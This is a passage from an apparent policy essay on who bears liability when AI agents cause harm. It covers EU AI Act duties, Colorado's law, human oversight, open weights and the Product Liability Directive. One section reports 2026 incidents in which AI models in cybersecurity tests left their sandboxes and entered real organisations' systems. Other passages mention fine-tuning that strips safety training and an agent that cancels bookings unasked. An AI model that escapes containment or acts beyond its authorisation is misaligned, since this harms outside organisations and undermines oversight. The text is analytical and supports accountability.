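The Expert Group wanted courts to hold missing logs against whoever should have kept or disclosed them. If two self-driving cars collide and one owner refuses to disclose her car's data, a court would presume that the data showed her car was at fault, unless she proved otherwise. If the car had never recorded the data, she could recover her loss from its producer. But the experts did not want everything logged. An AI doll that recorded children's conversations, for example, would harm their privacy more than the logs could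 justify.

Logs help prevent harm only if somebody reads them. The travel company could have an employee check 100 random refunds each day and stop the agent if three or more were wrong. With an error rate of 0.5%, this would produce a false alarm about once every ten weeks. If the rate jumped to 5%, the check would have a nearly 90% chance of catching it on the first day. The check has to run at weekends as well, because the software firm may update the agent on a Friday.

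Maintenance, the last duty in finding 16, mostly concerns such updates. A deployer that rents an agent cannot repair it, but it can use the contract to require notice of changes, and it can repeat its original tests whenever the model changes.

### Suspending the system and reporting problems

If deployers of high-risk systems have reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They do not need proof. This rule favours stopping early, which is sensible because the deployer can usually restart the system later, while people may never recover what they lose if it keeps running.

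A company will find it difficult to stop an AI system if it has nothing to replace it with. A travel company that has dismissed its refund staff will hesitate to turn off its refund agent during a strike, however clear its instructions to the person on duty. It therefore needs to keep some people who can handle refunds by hand, and to count their wages as part of the cost of the agent.

A *serious incident* triggers a stricter duty to report. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deployer must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This order makes sense because the provider can warn everyone else who uses the product. Hiring software that illegally discriminated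 would probably qualify as a serious incident. The refund agent's weekend of wrong cancellations probably would not, even if the rules covered the agent, because customers lost money and holidays but suffered no harm to their health or physical property. The travel company should still tell the software firm, whose other customers may have the same problem.

### Informing the people affected

Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them in fields such as hiring and credit. Under a separate rule in the Act, providers must design systems that deal directly with the public, including ordinary chatbots, so that people know they are talking to a machine.

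Telling customers about an AI agent gives them only modest protection. If the agent has already cancelled a customer's flight, knowing that it handles refunds will not help her unless she also knows how to reach someone who can reinstate the booking. It is more useful to tell customers in advance what the agent can do, for example that it can cancel a booking immediately. The company may also have to honour what the agent tells customers, as happened when a tribunal held a Canadian airline to its chatbot's advice.

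### The delay in Europe

None of the duties in Articles 26 and 27 applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments postponing them are in force. Deployers, like developers, have until December 2027 to comply for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many high-risk systems will stay exempt for longer, because the Act covers systems already on the market at those dates only if their design later changes significantly. If the travel company starts using ranking software in November 2027, it may have no duties under Article 26 until the software firm redesigns the product. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The rule gives private companies an incentive to buy early and keep old systems, which is odd for a safety law. Ordinary negligence law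 still applies, and a court could look at Article 26 to see what a careful deployer would do.

### Colorado drops its duty of reasonable care

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have required both deployers and developers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of their systems every year. After delays and a federal lawsuit, the state repealed the law in May 2026, shortly before it was due to take effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the replacement drops all three requirements.

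From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require deployers to announce beforehand that they use an automated system. If the system contributes to a bad outcome, such as a refused loan or job, they have 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person affected can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review the decision. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) lists the fields covered, which include employment, housing, lending and healthcare but not travel refunds. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, but only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act.

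Colorado may start enforcing its law after the duties take effect. xAI has challenged the law, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the state's detailed rules in November to make that request, and might not do so. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) reports that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law.

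Colorado's new law is easier to apply to a particular case, and a rejected applicant may get more from an explanation than from a risk assessment she will never read. But the old duty applied before anyone had been refused. An applicant knows that an employer turned her down, but she can't tell from that whether its software turns down twice as many women as men. Someone has to look at all the results to find that out, and Colorado no longer requires deployers to do so.

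### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Singapore, the EU and Colorado all rely on people to check what AI systems do. Such human oversight could create more of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", an idea she developed from accidents such as the Three Mile Island nuclear meltdown and the crash of Air France flight 447. A deployer can blame the clerk who approved the refund, and the public may blame her too, as participants in the hospital experiments blamed the nurse.

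Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether reviewers can do the job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. The experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, but reviewers who hardly ever see an error may be even less alert.

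Adding a human reviewer can also make a good system's results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they do not cover today's agents, but better systems probably make it harder for a reviewer to improve the results.

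The refund example shows how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 daily refunds exceed $100, and eight of the ten mistakes are among them. Those eight cost $480 each, and the other two cost $80 each. Checking a refund properly takes three minutes, so to check all 800 the company needs five clerks working eight-hour shifts at $30 an hour.

| | Cost of mistakes per day | Cost of clerks per day | Total |
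|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Clerks catch six of the eight | $1,120 | $1,200 | $2,320 |
| Clerks catch two of the eight | $3,040 | $1,200 | $4,240 |

The clerks have to catch at least three of the eight mistakes to be worth their wages. This is hard because 99 of every 100 refunds they see are fine. If they wrongly refused 1% of the good ones, about eight customers a day would be denied a refund they were owed. If the company hired one clerk instead of five, she would have 36 seconds for each refund. She would be the moral crumple zone, because her name would be on every approval even though she didn't have time to read most of them.

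Defenders of human oversight can reply that such a clerk does not count as oversight, because a reviewer needs competence, time and the authority to say no. The law partly requires this. Article 26 demands competence, training and authority but does not mention time, although a court could treat time as part of the "necessary support". Colorado requires a trained reviewer who can overrule the system and does not simply defer to it. An October draft of the state's rules, described in National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), went further. If a manager saw a tool's recommendation and made a matching decision, the law would presume that the tool had influenced it, even if the manager had interviewed every candidate. The radiologists' results suggest that this presumption is realistic.

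Reviewing a decision after a complaint is easier than approving hundreds in advance, because the person complaining gives a reason to doubt the decision and perhaps new facts. But review helps only those who ask for it, and Colorado requires it only where it is commercially reasonable. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence, and the relevant factors include the cost of the review and the possible harm to the consumer.

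Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks public bodies should have to show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt a system. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require such oversight, he found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the requirement can make faulty systems seem acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Act's approach to oversight suits AI agents, which companies buy so that people do not have to follow every step.

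The travel company could apply Green's test without waiting for a law. Each day it could slip a few refunds it knows are wrong into the clerks' queue and count how many the clerks catch, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage screens. If the clerks miss most of them, the company should give them more time or stop letting the agent handle large refunds.

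## Who is responsible when control is shared, transferred or given up?

The travel company can lower its refund limit and test its clerks, but the model behind its agent stays on the laboratory's servers, and the laboratory can change it at any time. Other arrangements leave the firm that trained the model with less control. A company may retrain a model, or download one whose weights the developer has published. Laboratories also give unreleased models to outside firms for testing. In each case, a firm can say, often truthfully, that the harm arose in a part of the system that somebody else ran.

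### A hosted model after the sale

Unlike a carmaker, which loses most of its power over a car when the customer drives it away, a laboratory that hosts its own model keeps that power after the sale, so its duties cannot end there. The Expert Group wanted producers to monitor their products after selling them, and to answer for later defects as long as they still control the updates.

How much the laboratory should do depends on what it knows, which can change within a day. Nobody had told it of any trouble on the Saturday when the flights were wrongly cancelled. Suppose the software firm reports the fault on Monday, and on Tuesday a hotel chain's agent, which another firm built on the same model, starts cancelling rooms. The laboratory is far more responsible for the hotel rooms than for the flights, because by then it could have warned its other customers or brought back the old version.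 In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), the communication scholar Martin Hilbert makes a similar point with an American case about cyberbullying. He reads the case as establishing that parents must keep supervising a child once they know of harmful conduct online, and he thinks companies have the same continuing duty towards the AI systems they run.

A host can also detect harms that nobody else can. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this amounts to 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. Only OpenAI can see how common the pattern is and whether a new version makes it worse, since a family sees only one relative's conversations. The duty to look for these harms therefore has to fall on OpenAI.

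Some businesses negotiate terms under which the laboratory does not keep their conversations. A travel company has good reason to want this, since its conversations contain passengers' names and travel plans. But the laboratory can then no longer look for patterns in the conversations, so the software firm and the travel company have to do the monitoring themselves. The laboratory should tell both companies this before they sign, because they may assume that it still checks.

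### When adapting a model makes a company its provider

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act makes a deployer, distributor or any other firm the provider of a high-risk system, with the developer's duties, if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Suppose the travel company notices that its refund agent summarises letters well and uses it to rank job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company would be the provider of hiring software and would have to manage its risks and prepare technical documents, even though it trained nothing and wrote perhaps a paragraph of new instructions.

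The software firm would stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate, hand over the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. That is fair to a supplier whose customer ignored the warning, but a supplier could include the warning routinely, even if it suspects that many customers use the agent for hiring. The travel company would then have to give the authorities documents that it does not know how to write.

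The test for general-purpose models is different. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others. The company's duties as a provider then cover only its changes, so it must describe the new training data, for instance.

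If the laboratory trained its model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the software firm retrained it on old refund conversations with 10<sup>21</sup>, the firm would have to use 10,000 times as much computation before it became the model's provider. The Commission expected few modifications to reach this threshold at first.

This rule is simple and spares thousands of small firms paperwork that would help nobody. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous it has become. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A firm that did the same and sold access to the result would take on none of a model provider's duties under the guidelines.

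Qi's team used OpenAI's own retraining service, so OpenAI could in principle have screened the examples and tested the retrained model. Hilbert thinks some liability should shift from the developer to the customer when the customer strips the safeguards from a hosted model. That seems right if the customer hides what it is doing. But a developer that sells retraining and never tests the retrained models is ignoring a risk that researchers have publicly demonstrated.

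### Published weights

In his essay on dri.es, Buytaert favours open weights and would assign duties wherever somebody still has control. Model developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Repositories, the sites where people download models, would be responsible for showing where a model came from and for the integrity of its files. System builders would be responsible for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with his own software, Drupal. The Drupal project is not responsible when somebody builds a fraudulent website with its free code, but it is responsible for how it handles a security flaw. Its team keeps the flaw private until a fix is ready, then tells site owners to upgrade.

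The Drupal example suggests that, after releasing a model, a developer can still publish a warning about a fault and offer a better version. Careful users will switch to the new version, but a fraudster will keep the old one.

The main reason for stricter duties before release is that later duties work on people with something to lose, such as a bar owner with a licence. Somebody who runs a downloaded model on his own computer to commit a crime has no licence, and the police may never learn which model he used. Buytaert accepts that the developer cannot withdraw every copy of a released model, monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place, and that once a sufficiently dangerous model is released, it might be too late for anyone to prevent a catastrophe.

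He would still let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move it to another country or website. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached that level of danger, though he expected one to.

These conditions would be hard to meet even for a model that really was dangerous. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, every later developer can argue that its own adds little risk. A government also cannot show what an unreleased model can do unless the developer tests it properly and shares the results, and a developer that wants to publish has little reason to test thoroughly. Before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, the developer should have to show what the model can do with its refusals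 removed. For ordinary models, this would be a pointless expense.

The two sides may disagree less than their public dispute suggests. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights in 2026, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban them. According to Buytaert, Amodei denied this, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

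EU law already distinguishes between models in roughly this way. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. The United States has gone the other way on open-weight models, the only models whose release nobody can reverse. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* reports that the Trump administration told developers its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover them.

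A strict rule could remove some of the benefits of openness. Buytaert worries that only the largest laboratories could satisfy it, and that other organisations would depend on systems they cannot inspect. Hilbert adds that open models can help when closed ones refuse to cooperate on safety grounds. He thinks that, with adequate warnings, responsibility for an open model could move from its developer to deployers and users. That works between a developer and a business that reads the warning, but it does little for a pensioner who receives a fraudulent letter written with the model.

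### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers also share control of a model before release when they pay an outside firm to test it. In one common kind of cybersecurity test, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers inside a closed environment. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google left such environments and entered the systems of real organisations. All three companies had worked with Irregular, a security testing firm. OpenAI also reported a "testing-environment misconfiguration" in tests that Irregular ran on its models.

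Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, affecting three organisations. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and says that one or both of them could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the tests as they ran, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. It says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

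Meta described the fault differently a week later. In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz), its spokesman blames "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access. Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full review once it had the facts. ComplexDiscovery, a news site, later noted that Meta had not yet released a full report.

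Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's position that the Gemini model did no damage, stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and was not misaligned. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, on the changes its partner had "now made to their testing processes". The tests took place in May. Google saw no need to announce them because it believed its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

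Irregular has admitted to human error. It had given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet address, and some test environments had internet access by mistake. CyberScoop reports that the firm found critical gaps in its security practices and plans better documentation and monitoring, but argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for common standards on when to allow it. One critic told The Record that an outsider could not check anything in the post, which gave no dates and named nobody in charge of the fixes.

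Irregular was probably the cheapest cost avoider, since one careful check of its environments would have protected all of its customers. That does not excuse the AI companies. Anthropic had run its models without the safeguards in their public versions to measure what the models could do, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A company that turns off its own safeguards and relies on another firm's containment has a strong reason to inspect that containment. Anthropic also held evidence of the incidents. The earliest dated from April, and when Anthropic began its review on 23 July, it found all three by the next day.

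Meta's statement may be accurate about the cause, but it leaves out what Meta did to check the environment or read the records. Google's claim that its safety checks worked is weaker, because the check it describes was the model's own decision to stop, made after it had already entered someone else's systems. The model was right to stop, but someone had still given it the wrong target and the means to get in.

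Anthropic's formula is good for prevention, because two firms can each have a full duty to check that an environment is closed, without either duty reducing the other. Dividing responsibility into percentages matters only when somebody has to pay, and the organisations whose systems the models entered had no contract with either firm that might settle who should pay.

### One payer or several

Under the Expert Group's finding 11, only the operator with more control over the risk would pay. The victim would not have to sue two companies if she could tell which one to sue. In the refund case, she would have to know whether the software firm's standing instructions mattered more than the travel company's permissions, and each company would argue that the other had more control.

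The rule's scope is another difficulty. The experts mainly had in mind machines that move through public spaces. The rule could therefore leave out diagnostic or trading software that does great damage without moving, or a smart appliance that burns down a house with guests inside. If the rule doesn't list the technologies it covers, a company might learn only from a judge, after the accident, which rule had applied to it. Victims of small losses would get the least help because they have the least reason to go to court.

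The law could instead name the payer in advance for each kind of use, as it already does for nuclear plants. For refund agents, the payer should be the travel company, because its customers know who it is and already have a contract with it. The company could then recover money from the other firms. This works less well for the organisations whose systems the test models entered, since nobody had thought to name a payer for them.

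Findings 29 to 31 cover victims who cannot tell which firm failed. In the experts' example, a smart home's alarm does not call the police during a burglary. Different firms made the alarm, made the home system and did the installation, and the owner can show that something failed but not which part. If the firms cooperated closely enough to count as a "commercial and technological unit", they would be *jointly and severally liable*, so the owner could claim her whole loss from any of them. A court would consider whether they marketed the parts together, how much the parts depend on one another technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

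An AI company and its evaluator might not qualify. Their evaluation needs both a model and an environment, but they do not market the two together, and the evaluator Irregular worked with several rival laboratories. The software firm and the laboratory that supplies the refund agent's model might not qualify either, since the firm could switch to another laboratory's model.

Whether the three firms count as a unit matters a great deal if one of them goes bankrupt. Suppose the wrong cancellations cost customers $150,000, and a court holds all three firms liable and attributes 50% of the loss to the software firm, 30% to the travel company and 20% to the laboratory, but the software firm has no money left.

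| Rule | Customers receive | Travel company pays | Laboratory pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm owes only its own share | $75,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint liability to customers, separate shares between firms | $150,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| The same, but the laboratory and software firm are a unit | $150,000 | $45,000 | $105,000 |

The last two rows follow from Finding 31. Firms are usually jointly liable to the victim, but when one pays and seeks reimbursement, each of the others owes only its own share. The exception is members of a unit, who jointly owe their combined share.

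The laboratory would object to paying 70% of the loss for 20% of the fault. The best reply is that somebody has to bear the bankrupt firm's share, and the laboratory chose its business partner while the passengers did not. The laboratory could ask the software firm for proof of insurance before they market a product together. But large laboratories might stop working with small firms, or loosen their ties just enough to avoid being treated as a unit.

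These cases will be harder when agents deal with other companies' agents. The travel company's agent might ask an airline's agent to "release" a seat, intending only a check on whether the seat could be released, and the airline's agent might cancel the seat. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that existing technical standards let such agents check each other's permission to connect, but do not establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone validly authorized it to act. The paper proposes registering every agent to an identified person or company. With a register, the passenger would know whom to sue, but not which of the two companies was at fault.

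### Hilbert's layers of intention

Hilbert proposes a five-layer framework that divides responsibility by intention. He argues that a learning system always starts with a goal somebody chose, and that people make further deliberate choices at every later stage.

| Layer | What people decide | Who decides in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system learns to aim for | The laboratory |
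| 1. Training | The data, the feedback and the refusals | The laboratory |
| 2. Deployment | The instructions, audience and safeguards | The software firm and the travel company |
| 3. Use | The particular request | The customer |
| 4. Duty of care | How to watch for harm and correct it | Mainly the travel company |

At each layer, attribution depends on whether the decision was the party's own and how specifically the party intended the result. Causation depends on whether the decision contributed to a foreseeable kind of harm that a reasonable alternative would have made less likely. Apportionment then divides responsibility into shares based on these findings, with joint liability where nobody can separate the contributions.

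Hilbert explains the grading with dice. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way knows what it will show. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not the roll, so he is responsible for the odds and for warning people about bad runs. The laboratory is like the maker of the fair die. It chose how readily its model would act but did not choose any particular cancellation, so it could have been careless but not malicious. The software firm knew that this model could cancel bookings, so its decision to skip testing was more directly connected to the harm.

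Judging responsibility by intention will usually lead to the same conclusion as judging it by control. The two differ when a developer publishes its model's weights, because it intended the release but has no control afterwards. Hilbert's approach makes it easier to see why the developer may still owe something years later, although tracing the harm back to the decision to publish has much the same effect.

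Hilbert's claim that the chain of intention never breaks shows only that there is always a person upstream. The people who deliberately designed the laboratory's chips and built its offices are upstream too. Whether someone upstream should pay depends on foreseeability and on what a reasonable firm would have done, as in ordinary negligence. Hilbert's table also places investors beside developers at Layer 0, which is right only for investors who help to choose the objective, not for a teacher who invests through a pension fund.

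Hilbert acknowledges that courts lack some of the tools they would need, such as a settled way to divide responsibility when one company supplies data, another trains the model, a third retrains it and a fourth deploys it. In a case over a teenager's suicide, Google remained a defendant even though it did not run the chatbot, because it had allegedly contributed technology to the chatbot's maker while knowing the risks. Hilbert prefers the model of American toxic waste law, under which a company that contributed to the pollution has to prove that it should pay less. He also mentions the American vaccine fund, which collects a tax on every dose and pays about 60% of its awards through settlements, without any finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

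The other gaps concern proof, time of sale and speed. Victims can't see inside a model, so once a foreseeable kind of harm has occurred, Hilbert would make the company show that it took adequate care. In product law, courts traditionally ask whether a product was defective when it was sold, which doesn't suit hosted or modified models. Lawsuits take years, so he wants a specialised agency, like the American regulators for medicines and consumer finance, that can act before harm happens.

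Shifting the burden of proof to the AI company and its evaluator would help more than any formula for dividing responsibility between them. When a test goes wrong, they have all the records and the victim has none. Each also has a good reason to produce any that show the other was at fault.

### What each business can control

BSA, a trade association for software companies, holds that each business should be responsible for what it can control. Its *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation* (December 2025) proposes separate duties for developers, integrators and deployers, each with a list of actions that create a legal presumption of reasonable care. It opposes strict liability because a careful developer could end up paying for a deployer's bad decision. It compares this to holding an egg vendor liable when a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall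 ill.

Much of this is consistent with basing responsibility on control. The travel company should not be able to blame the laboratory for its own failure to staff the weekend. The egg comparison works because every baker knows that eggs need cooking and has an oven. The refund agent's case is more like that of a baker whose supplier switches, without telling anyone, to eggs that need ten more minutes, so that the baker still controls the oven but no longer knows how long the eggs must cook to be safe.

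Developers often do keep deployers in that position, as the missing safety results for most agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* suggest. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations that build, supply, fund or use AI. They made the map because they were concerned that resources and control are concentrated at the top of this network while use and risk spread rapidly at the bottom, but the map does not prove this.

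Contracts can widen the difference between a company's share of the fault and its share of the loss. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid in the past year. Suppose the travel company pays $12,000 a year for its refund agent and has compensated its customers for the whole $150,000. The software firm is solvent this time and responsible for half, or $75,000, but the contract limits its payment to $12,000. If the travel company has no claim against the laboratory, with which it has no contract, it bears $138,000, or 92% of the loss, though it was only 30% at fault. The limit also means that the software firm would save very little by testing its next update properly.

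It is hard to establish how often firms shift risk to one another, because the terms are usually private and, as Cen and colleagues warn, public documents omit private deals. A large bank can negotiate better terms. Even a small travel company may get a lower price in return for accepting the risk, which would be a fair bargain if it knew how large the risk was, but without test results it can only guess.

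Individual users have even less bargaining power. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to disclaimers such as the line under ChatGPT that tells people to check important information. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, in a confident tone. Their article is an opinion piece, and they accept that some users also have duties, such as lawyers who file invented cases. But a warning is a poor safeguard when readers cannot tell which answers are wrong, and a company that offers a chatbot to lonely teenagers has far more control over the risks than the teenagers do.

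BSA's principle needs a limit, because a firm can partly choose what it controls through the contracts it writes and the information it withholds. Firms should be free to agree who ultimately bears a cost, but their agreement should not reduce what they owe to passengers or to organisations outside the contract.

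## Who pays when safeguards fail?

EU law stops firms from using a contract to reduce what they owe to a person their product has injured. The rule is Article 15 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Unlike the old law, it expressly counts software as a product.

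Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person has to prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, so two customers with the same complaint may have different rights if one used an AI agent launched in November 2026 and the other used one launched in January 2027.

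### Control that lasts after the sale

The 1985 law suited products that manufacturers no longer controlled after sale. A manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The software firm behind the refund agent could have shown this easily, because the agent had asked customers for confirmation until the firm switched models.

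The new directive deals with such cases through "manufacturer's control", which Article 4(5) defines in two ways. A manufacturer has control over adding a component, supplying an update or modifying the product if it does so itself, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. It also has control if it is able to supply updates, directly or through another firm, even if it has never supplied one. This is broader than control in the ordinary sense, because the firm need not know of a fault or intend to fix it.

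The definition changes the date at which a court judges the product. Under Article 7(2)(e), if the manufacturer kept control after the sale, that date is when the product left its control. Suppose the software firm starts selling an agent in January 2027, and in June researchers show how strangers can trick such agents into deleting customers' files. If the firm can still update the agent, a customer who loses her files to this trick in September can argue that she was entitled to protection against it because the industry knew about it by then.

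Under Article 11(2) of the directive, a firm can no longer avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the product's release if the defect is due to software, an update, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification, as long as that cause was within the manufacturer's control. The missing safety update is the most demanding item, because a firm can become liable by doing nothing. However, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists.

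Under Article 8(2), a firm that substantially modifies another manufacturer's product outside that manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself once it puts the modified product on the market. If the original manufacturer authorised the change, the change is within its control and it cannot easily avoid responsibility for the result. A laboratory that sells retraining on its own servers authorises each retraining, so it would struggle to blame the customer alone for a dangerous outcome. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. This test does not depend on the amount of computing power used, unlike the one in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. Retraining that removes a model's refusals could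 therefore meet the Article 8(2) test even if it costs only a few cents.

Control is harder to establish for open-weight models. A developer cannot update copies on other people's computers, but the licences for open models usually allow anyone to modify them, and a victim could argue that this is consent. If so, a developer would be treated as controlling thousands of versions it had never seen. Courts will probably resist this reading, though the directive's articles do not rule it out. A volunteer programmer who publishes a model for free is less likely to be liable, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may not qualify for this exclusion, since supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial.

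A firm can also end its control by giving up the ability to supply updates. It would still be responsible for defects that existed by then but not for later ones, so some firms may be tempted to abandon old versions early. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will limit this practice for many connected devices and programs by requiring their makers to fix security flaws for a set period.

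### What the passengers could claim

The directive would not compensate the passengers for the weekend of wrong cancellations. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. Financial losses count only if they follow from one of these, as when an injured person cannot earn. A passenger who had to buy another ticket has lost only money. She might argue that the agent corrupted her data by deleting the booking, but the booking records belong to the travel company and the airline, which keep them for business.

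The directive would apply if the example were slightly different. Suppose the agent also stores customers' travel documents and photographs. A customer asks, "Could you free up some space?" The new version treats this as an instruction, as it did with refunds, and deletes her wedding pictures. She pays €900 to a specialist, who recovers half of them. She can claim the €900 and, if her country's law allows compensation for distress, a further sum for the pictures she has lost.

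The software firm would be liable as the agent's manufacturer, and Article 11(2) would stop it from arguing that the agent was safe when it first went on sale. The laboratory would be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component if its model made the agent defective. It has a possible defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product. The laboratory would argue that any sensible design requires confirmation before deleting a customer's files. The software firm would reply that the previous model asked for confirmation without being told to. A court that found both liable could make either pay the full €900 and leave them to divide the cost under national law.

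The travel company's liability under the directive depends largely on how the agent is branded. If the agent carries the company's name in a way that presents the company as its maker, the company counts as a manufacturer, even though it wrote none of the code. If the agent carries the software firm's name, the travel company is at most a distributor. It then pays only if no responsible firm in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request. A deployer's decisions about permissions and staffing, such as letting the agent delete files without approval, matter mainly under contract and negligence law, because the directive is about making products.

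If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can also claim against its importer or authorised representative inside the EU, so American laboratories cannot avoid European customers' claims by staying out of Europe. A contract between the firms cannot limit what the customer receives. The clause that capped the software firm's payment at $12,000 would therefore still bind the travel company but not the customer. Article 12 also allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover its losses from a small software supplier. This protects a start-up whose code ends up in a large company's product, but not the laboratory.

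A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it had control of the product. The firm's own ignorance is not enough. The defence would fail for the deleted photographs, because a day of trying the new version on old conversations would probably have revealed the problem. It might succeed for behaviour in a large model that no existing test could find, which is the kind of accident that worried Matthias. Liability under the directive is therefore not quite strict for the least predictable systems. Member states can keep existing laws that remove this defence, or remove it for particular categories of product if they can show a public interest. A state that wanted to close Matthias's gap for advanced AI could start by removing the defence for those systems.

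### Proving that a model was defective

The customer with the missing photographs cannot inspect the model. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the firms to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The firms can ask the judge to protect their trade secrets, but if they withhold evidence they were ordered to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

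The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. An agent that deletes photographs in answer to a question seems a good example. A subtler failure, such as a medical program that slightly underestimates one group's risk, would not be obvious, but Article 10(4) lowers the standard of proof for such cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The firms can then try to prove the opposite.

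These rules partly address Hilbert's complaint that victims cannot see inside a model. They help less when the evidence never existed, because Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has. The Expert Group wanted courts to hold missing logs against whoever should have kept them. A claimant under the directive would instead need to rely on one of the other presumptions or on national rules of evidence.

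### An unreleased model that attacks a company

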